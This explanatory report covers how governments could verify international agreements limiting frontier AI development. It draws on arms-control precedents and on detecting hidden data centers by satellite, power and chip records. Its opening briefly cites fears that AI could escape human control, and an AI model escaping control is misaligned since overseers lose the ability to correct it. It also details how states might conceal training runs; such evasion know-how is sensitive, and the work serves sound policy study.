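# Verifying AI agreements across borders: how a government could monitor risky work in another country's labs

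## What would one government have to verify in another country's labs?

Verification means collecting evidence about another party's conduct and using it to judge whether that party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring means only collecting the evidence, and states do it with or without an agreement. Governments have done both for decades in arms control, where they count missiles and account for nuclear material. Verification of AI agreements is much newer. It exists because many researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, think advanced AI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. A government that limits its own developers for these reasons will want to know that a rival is doing the same.

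Most of the risky work happens in frontier labs, the companies and institutes that develop the most capable AI models. An agreement would bind states, so each government would be responsible for the private firms on its territory. It would have to show another government what those firms do without revealing their secrets.

By the start of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but they had not agreed to limit AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump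 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### How developers build a frontier model

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes data, algorithms and compute as the three main ingredients of a model. The data are the text, images and other material the model learns from. The algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working model. Compute is the chips and processing time this requires.

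Development begins with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, that determine how the model behaves. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Further training, called post-training, then gives the model new skills or changes its behaviour. Running the model to get answers or actions is called inference. Inference has become more important with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A developer can now get better results from a model by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run.

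Of the main inputs to AI development (compute, data and algorithms), only compute takes up much physical space. Chips are expensive, cross borders, and sit in buildings that use power and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists traces that a foreign government might detect: heat in infrared satellite images, electricity use, customs records, and large payments for hardware. Data and algorithms leave almost no such traces, and the code for a new training method fits on a memory stick.

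Even the traces of compute show only that a data center exists and roughly how big it is, not what its chips are computing. Training, post-training and inference can all run on the same machines. Harack and colleagues consider it very difficult to distinguish workloads (particular jobs on a set of chips), even with substantial data about hardware use.

### Three kinds of rule

An agreement could include many kinds of promises, from publishing test results to limiting military models. The rules that would slow development itself fall into three groups, listed here from easiest to hardest to verify: a cap on the size of training runs, a ban on certain research, and a halt to all gains in capability.

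*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of the cap. The proposed agreement would ban every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose researchers believe superintelligent AI threatens human extinction. The cap is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's figures.

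A compute threshold like this is the easiest rule to check because breaking it takes a lot of hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measure, performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when a training run keeps it about half busy. Sixteen H100s would then need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need a little over three weeks. The MIRI draft accordingly forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The lower threshold is leakier: the same 16 chips would reach 10²² in about two weeks.)

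Even a cap on training compute, the easiest rule to verify, is hard to enforce. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged it difficult to verify against a determined state, partly because the state could split one large run among many sites of a few thousand chips each. The cap also limits danger only indirectly, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their cap with restrictions on research.

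Research is much harder to see. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) draws on Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in all. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers eventually need larger tests, which are easier for a verifier to see. It also helps the verifier that few people can push the frontier. Scher estimates that they number in the tens of thousands.

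That last advantage shrinks with automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems, because software can run in many places at once. To verify a ban on this practice, a government would also have to know what people ask their models to do, since a model that can fix a bank's software can also fix the training code for its own successor. However, Scher thinks intrusive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

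He also expects criminal penalties to deter much of the research. He informally estimates that a legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. A large drop is plausible, since companies and investors tend to avoid crimes even where detection is patchy. The estimate has little bearing on a government that secretly breaks the ban with its own staff.

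A halt to all capability gains includes the cap and the research ban but goes further. Scher argues that a durable halt must cover compute, algorithms and data together, because progress in one can make up for restrictions on another. The halt would have to cover post-training and heavier use of inference, since either can give an existing model new abilities. The verifier would also have to measure the capabilities of models, including those their owners have never shown to anyone. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described the science of such tests as still in its early stages.

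### Four tasks for the verifier

Whatever the rule, someone has to find out what the chips were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) divides that job into four tasks. It is a working paper whose lead author works at RAND, an American research institute. It uses two terms from computer security, "Prover" for the party that tries to show its compliance, honestly or not, and "Verifier" for the party that checks. The process starts with declarations, in which owners and users of large amounts of compute report what they own and what they did with it.

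Suppose the rule is a cap on training, and China declares a data center with 50,000 chips that it says ran only inference for paying customers in October. An American verifier would have to do the following.

1. Check that the chips did the declared work. The log might describe inference while the chips were training a new model.
2. Check that the declared work obeys the rule. An honest log can still describe a violation. A Prover might openly declare a model that lacks a required approval, or training data with forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
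3. Check that known data centers have no unreported use. The log might be true for 40,000 of the chips and leave out the other 10,000.
4. Check that no unknown data centers exist. The forbidden run might take place in a building that China never declared, or on chips scattered over many small sites.

The division is useful mainly because it exposes weak spots. If the Verifier would catch 90 percent of false logs, openly declared breaches and unreported uses, but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, a rational cheat would hide a data center. The overall chance of detection would then be about 20 percent, however much money went into checking logs. Baker and colleagues also note that several small violations, each below the limit for its own task, can add up to a large one. They suggest setting the limit for each task lower than the overall limit.

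Their scheme covers only work that takes thousands of high-end chips over several months, a restriction they defend partly as protection against government overreach. By the arithmetic above, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a run. The four tasks therefore suit a cap near the frontier of AI development. A stricter cap would need methods that can verify smaller runs, and an experiment on eight chips falls far below what the scheme covers.

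### The burden of proving a negative

A government looking for unreported use or unknown data centers is trying to establish that something is absent. Harack and colleagues point out that absence is harder to prove than presence. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but if it wants to prove that it lacks the capability, or that no team on its territory is working on a banned project, it can open building after building and still leave doubt about the rest.

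The best method found so far is to account for how chip time is used. Chips are finite in number, so each hour of chip time that the Verifier can account for leaves less for cheating. If a state owns N chips and the Verifier confirms V chip-hours of permitted work over T hours, at most N × T − V chip-hours remain for a violation. Once that remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the Verifier has shown that no such run took place, without searching every building.

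Even a small gap in the accounting can hide a violation, though. If inspectors account for 98 percent of all chip time over two months in a country with 100,000 H100s, the missing 2 percent equals 2,000 chips running for the whole period. That is enough for the run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP mentioned above if the country can pool the unaccounted chip time. The calculation also depends on knowing N, which a secret chip factory would make wrong. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than hunt for hidden data centers. Tracking is easier because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of those chips.

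Missile treaties also required proof of compliance, but missiles are easier to count. A missile always has a military purpose, so a treaty can limit missiles themselves. A data center might be used for hospitals one month and to train a forbidden model the next, with no change visible by satellite. Models can also be copied. A state that cuts up a missile in front of inspectors has one fewer missile, but deleting a model from a server doesn't show whether copies exist elsewhere.

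AI development should be easier to monitor than work on cyber weapons, which a programmer can build with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. Harack and colleagues estimated that training even a middling AI system cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars when they wrote. They conclude that nobody can yet verify rules on data center computations, but that a few years of serious effort could probably make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss. Verification would still depend on monitoring equipment that somebody would first have to build and install.

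### Verification and enforcement

Verification ends with a judgment about compliance. Enforcement, the response to a violation, requires different powers, which other parties often hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, mostly refers apparent breaches to governments through the UN Security Council and leaves the response to them. For AI, Baker and colleagues list possible responses that range from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. Some hardware would combine verification and enforcement. For example, a chip built to run only approved work would both show compliance and compel it. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to consent before anyone used such a power.

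Detecting cheating and punishing it are each of limited use without the other. Harack and colleagues explain why with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two players do better if both show restraint than if both cheat, yet each is tempted to cheat while the other complies. Restraint can last when the players meet repeatedly, but only if each can detect and punish the other's cheating.

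Private labs complicate the judgment, because a company may break a rule without its government's knowledge or with its quiet approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report violations. A government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its silence would count as a sign of complicity. They would also allow the Verifier to presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as is done in nuclear non-proliferation.

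All of this assumes that the evidence arrives in time for a response to make a difference. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning signs that are reliable and early enough to reveal a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage in advanced AI.

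## How have governments inspected sites in other countries before?

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements that records 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written after a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the database to ask what kind of inspection an AI treaty would need.

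Researchers found that the number of parties to a treaty largely predicts who does the inspecting. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other 95 percent of the time, and only 4.9 percent of the mechanisms rely on inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with many members, that share rises to 47.4 percent. Two governments can arrange visits between themselves, but hundreds of mutual visits are hard to coordinate. States also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

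The type of treaty also affects which monitoring tools are used. States watch each other from outside with national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with these tools and seven that forbid hiding things from them, all in bilateral treaties. International organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors left on site, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

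These figures count what negotiators wrote into treaties, so they give little evidence of how well the inspections worked. Individual cases are more useful for that. If it followed past agreements, a deal between only the United States and China would have each country send inspectors to the other, an arrangement with a close precedent.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The best known was the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet Union planned to keep building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of a history of the American inspection effort, the SS-20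 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Both missiles travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars.

The negotiators' answer was to watch the factory gate. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant. The inspection protocol in the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987) set out the routine:

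1. The Soviet side declared any shipment big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage before it reached the gate.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle leaving the plant. They had to let through anything too small or too light.
3. If the Soviets declared that a large vehicle held no such missile, the inspectors could look inside. The Soviets then had to show that any large container in it was harmless.
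4. If the declaration said that there was a missile, the inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the missile inside.

The eight openings deterred cheating because the inspectors chose the canisters at random. Suppose 40 canisters left the plant in a year and five hid banned missiles. Eight random openings would have about a 31 percent chance of missing all five, but the inspectors could check the other canisters with imaging equipment.

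The first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988, but their imaging system still wasn't working a year later, according to FAS. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without it. Soviet inspectors had the same right to monitor a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. They started with a measuring tape and a fixed rod, and patrolled a two-mile fence on foot.

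The Utah plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, and had stopped making motors for banned missiles before the treaty was signed. The United States accepted inspection there to make the arrangement reciprocal. The American general in charge praised the company's cooperation after what FAS calls a difficult start. He promised that escorts would stay with the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

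Gate monitoring would suit an agreement that tracks AI chips, because inspectors could count the chips leaving a factory or entering a data center without seeing anything else inside. It would do little to control models. Unlike a missile, which has to leave the factory to be useful, a model can be used in the building where it was trained or sent out over a network.

The treaty also let each side check the sites by satellite. For up to three years, each side could ask the other, six times a year, to display its longer-range mobile missiles at a chosen base. The host had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request. Satellite images would reveal little about what a data center's chips were computing, even with the roof open.

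The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspection rights ran out in 2001. Until then, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that American officials later dated a Russian violation to at least 2014. The treaty ended in August 2019. Continued inspection might not have caught the new missile, since the short-notice visits covered only declared and formerly declared sites. But an AI agreement meant to last would need inspection rights for as long as its limits apply.

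### Counting warheads that inspectors could barely see

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited long-range nuclear weapons. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more than that. The host country wanted to show inspectors the number of warheads without revealing the design.

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* describes how inspectors counted the warheads on a missile in a silo. Once they had chosen the missile, the host country could not remove any warheads from it. The inspectors watched the top of the silo, normally from within 50 metres, and checked that nothing leaving the area contained a warhead. The host could then take the missile's front section to a separate site and remove its outer shroud out of the inspectors' sight, while they watched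 or sealed every exit. The host could also cover the warheads, but the inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. The inspectors then had 15 minutes to count the warheads from up to five metres away.

Covers could themselves create doubts. A U.S. Department of Defense document records extra measurements and seals to confirm that the host had fitted each cover on the SS-25 missile in the same way as in an earlier demonstration.

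Inspectors sometimes used an instrument to check one narrow fact. Under the INF Treaty, they distinguished SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The equipment was simple. The START list of radiation equipment, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, includes a neutron detector, a measuring tape, a battery-powered light and a calculator.

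The successor treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and required more precise warhead counts. Each side declared how many warheads were on each individual missile, and inspectors could check that number. Every missile also had a unique identifier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the old method counted more than 5,900 deployed US warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

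New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28, though inspectors could gather more information on each one. The permanent watch at the Votkinsk missile plant had continued under START, but the Bush administration agreed to end it, and Russia rebuffed American efforts to restore it in the new treaty. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch by satellite. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

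An AI agreement could borrow the use of unique identifiers, applying them to chips, and the principle that an inspector should get the answer to one agreed question and as little else as possible. It is hard to find a question with an answer as clear as a warhead count. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for predicting whether an AI system will do harm, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute.

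### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks nuclear material in the way an auditor checks money. Under the standard agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and plant operators record every delivery and shipment. Inspectors compare the records with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

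Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left, so if inspectors find 515, 5 kilograms are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so this gap would matter, but it would not prove a diversion because measurement error could account for it. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

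Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, according to a video reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

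The accounting of chip time described earlier follows the same logic, except that inspectors can't repeat a count of past use. An inspector who doubts last month's plutonium count can measure the plutonium again because it is still there. Inspectors can also recount chips, but equipment that both sides trust has to record what the chips do while they are running.

Nuclear inspections are also a limited political precedent for the United States and China. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities in each, under voluntary agreements. Neither has opened its whole nuclear industry to international accounting, so a full inventory of their AI chips would go further than the nuclear treaties have required of them.

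### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check its declared reactors and fuel. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found weapon design documents. When the inspectors refused to hand back the documents, Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

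The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997 and which states can choose to accept. States that accept it must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and the buildings at each nuclear site. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the usual measuring points. They can get in within 24 hours, and in some cases with as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They made 183 such visits in 2018, out of 3,011 field checks.

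In 2019 and 2020, these visits turned up uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, the IAEA reported. But the agency remains cautious about ruling out undeclared material. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's statement for 2025, says that 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

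Inspectors can lose track of even declared material if the host country stops cooperating. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the International Atomic Energy Agency's board that inspectors could no longer verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

For AI, the Iraqi case shows the risk of inspecting only declared data centers, or only part of one. The reforms are harder to copy, because uranium particles can cling to a building for years but a finished training run leaves no similar trace to swab for. Inspectors would depend more on records, purchases and people. The wider reporting could be adapted to AI by having a state declare its chip-making equipment and AI research sites as well as its large data centers.

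### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. Verifying it is closer to verifying an AI agreement, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by risk and sets thresholds for each group. A plant must be declared if it makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and above ten tonnes it is open to routine inspection. For this group of chemicals, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) give at least 48 hours' notice. They tour the plant, compare its records with its equipment and may take samples. They can set their analysis software to report only chemicals on the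 treaty's lists, which protects the company's other secrets. OPCW inspectors also watched countries destroy their chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile by July 2023.

The two thresholds resemble the tiers that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. The software is also a useful model, if engineers can build an AI equivalent that reveals a forbidden workload and nothing else. But while chemists agree on the formula for thiodiglycol, Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some past inspection regimes did not require.

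AI inspectors would also be expensive to hire. According to the same paper, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW makes its own shortage of inspectors worse by limiting staff to seven years of service.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections when a member suspects that another has an undeclared site. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the host may have as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours of the request. The host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

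No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which would send inspectors to a site in another member country suspected of breaking the treaty. Even when Syria's government kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, other members relied on special investigation teams. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of requests to politics, since states hold back from accusing a suspected violator that has a great power as its patron. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

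A host country can still refuse an inspection. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, after its measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Visits under the INF and START treaties offer a more promising precedent. Each side had a yearly quota to use as it liked, so visits were routine and implied no accusation. If a US–China agreement included a similar quota for undeclared sites, inspectors could visit a suspicious building without their government first starting a diplomatic crisis. Neither INF nor START generally allowed quota visits to undeclared sites, and the host would still have to honour the right.

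### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the programme was under Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise.

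Outsiders had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

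The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a ban without inspection can fail for well over a decade, though inspections might not have saved the ban. In January 1991, American and British experts toured four sites run by Biopreparat, part of the Soviet program. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Later visits ended when the parties could not agree on access to military sites. A long effort to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001.

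Of all the precedents, the secret biological weapons programme looks most like secret AI research. The work needed only modest buildings, had a civilian explanation and was invisible from space, and an insider exposed it. An agreement that covers research would therefore need some way for scientists to report violations safely. Frontier AI should be easier to monitor in one respect, because its largest training runs still need thousands of chips, while a biological weapons programme can grow its material from a small sample.

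### Inspection as the price of market access

Commercial interests have led governments to accept foreign inspections that diplomacy could not secure. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Chinese authorities refused for years to let the Board inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

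In 2020 Congress passed a law to bar a company's shares from American markets if the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. China had been refusing such inspections, and well over 100 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which audit firms and audits to examine, see complete files and interview staff.

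More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access. The next year, the board reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits.

But companies could also avoid inspections by leaving US stock exchanges. In August 2022, five large state-owned Chinese firms, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange.

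The United States applies similar pressure to foreign drug makers. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no police powers in India or China, but it can keep a factory's products out of the American market if the factory refuses or obstructs an inspection. The agency makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year across drugs, food and other products. Inspectors check production records, laboratory data and the plant itself.

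The quality of these visits has been uneven. For years the FDA usually announced foreign inspections in advance, sometimes by up to 12 weeks, and its inspectors often relied on translators supplied by the factory. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad. A manufacturer's records can also be false. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer, pleaded guilty, and the two companies agreed to pay $500 million over substandard drugs and false data. A former employee had helped to bring the case.

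Both arrangements show that a foreign regulator can read confidential files in private companies, even in China, if the companies gain enough from allowing it. AI developers also want foreign customers, chips and investment, and a government could make access to any of these depend on inspection. The audit case suggests that foreign inspectors could limit the intrusion by checking the work of a lab's outside auditors and looking at the lab's own files only where needed. Threatening to withhold market access would not work on a secret government project, which has no customers to lose, and it may fail if a state expects a decisive military advantage from AI and is willing to give up the market for it.

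## What can be detected from outside the country?

The first nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did not provide for inspectors. Each side relied on national technical means such as satellites and radar, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). A government could start monitoring a rival's AI industry in the same way, without asking permission. It could look for the physical and financial traces that data centers leave and, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, use reports from whistleblowers. Records of chip production and sales also help, because companies outside China hold many of them.

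These methods are most useful for finding undeclared data centers. Only insiders and intercepted messages are likely to reveal what the chips in a known data center are computing.

### A hidden training run in numbers

Suppose a state secretly attempts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about ten times the size of the largest runs known in 2024, by Wasil and colleagues' figures. We assume it uses H100s, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of its maximum.

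10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

Ten thousand chips would finish the run in about 290 days. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site would need about 14 megawatts (MW).

That is small by current standards. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public database, that a Google data center in Nebraska has 237 MW of power for its computing equipment and as much computing power as 199,000 H100s. The hidden site would need about a seventeenth as much electricity. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

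Newer chips make the hidden site smaller still. Nvidia's GB200, which many data centers installed in 2025 and 2026, delivers roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws about 2 kilowatts with cooling. The same run would take about 1.2 million chip-days, so 4,000 chips would finish it in 290 days on about 8 MW. Epoch forecasts the same trend in Omaha, where it expects the site to have 4.5 times its present computing power by late 2028 on only 1.7 times the electricity.

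### Satellite and thermal images

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organization's analysts find sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then use commercial images, building permits, company statements and models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. The best clue is the cooling equipment, which usually stands around the building or on its roof. TechSpot reports that the analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units, and sometimes the fans on each unit. More cooling equipment indicates more heat, and therefore more electricity use and more chips.

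Satellites can photograph a large site many times before it opens, since the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's public database of these sites first covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent.

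Infrared images can also show whether a building gives off heat. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because chips produce a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images, including infrared ones, to work best when inspectors can then visit suspicious sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data center satellites can find is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. The estimate relies on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on the fairly small building that could house the chips. A site a tenth of that size can use the same cooling equipment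 as an ordinary commercial building.

By this measure, the 14 MW site in the example would be just large enough to find, while the 8 MW site with newer chips would be too small. The limit depends on heat and electricity use, so each generation of more efficient chips lets a state run more computing power without being detected. The figure is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They think even a site with 100,000 H100s could be hidden, though with difficulty. Training at a smaller scale, or across dispersed sites, lowers the chance of detection further.

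Images can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that some mapping data for American sites may be out of date and that new facilities may not yet appear in the images. The study estimated each site's power capacity from floor area because it couldn't read capacity directly. But lists of data centers also vary in accuracy, so images are still a useful independent check, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

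Open sources also reveal a good deal about China. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identified 856 organisations involved in building Chinese AI data centers. At least 88 had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The report put China's projected capacity at more than 750 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). If that figure counts operations at the precision common in training, it equals the capacity of roughly 750,000 H100 chips. The figure is a projection, however, and a finished building may have few chips in it.

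### Electricity use

An analyst who knows how much electricity a data center uses can estimate how much computing it does. The example site would use about 97 gigawatt-hours over 290 days. The same training would use about 56 gigawatt-hours on GB200s, so the estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside.

Satellites can photograph the power lines that supply a large site. Scher and colleagues note that even public images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of electricity. Meter readings are harder to get because the utilities that hold them are in the country under suspicion, so a foreign government would need their cooperation or a spy. But Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

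Electricity data can give a government a list of suspicious sites, but showing that one of them is an undeclared AI data center takes other evidence. A data center's electricity demand stays high day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using up to 500 MW. They also cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 MW. The estimate was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites.

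Electricity data is less helpful for verifying stricter agreements. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 H100s could complete a forbidden run in 290 days on about 140 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use electricity on a similar scale.

### Counting chips

Chips leave records before they reach any building, so a government can look for missing chips as well as hidden sites. The basic sum is simple:

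chips unexplained = chips made − chips located

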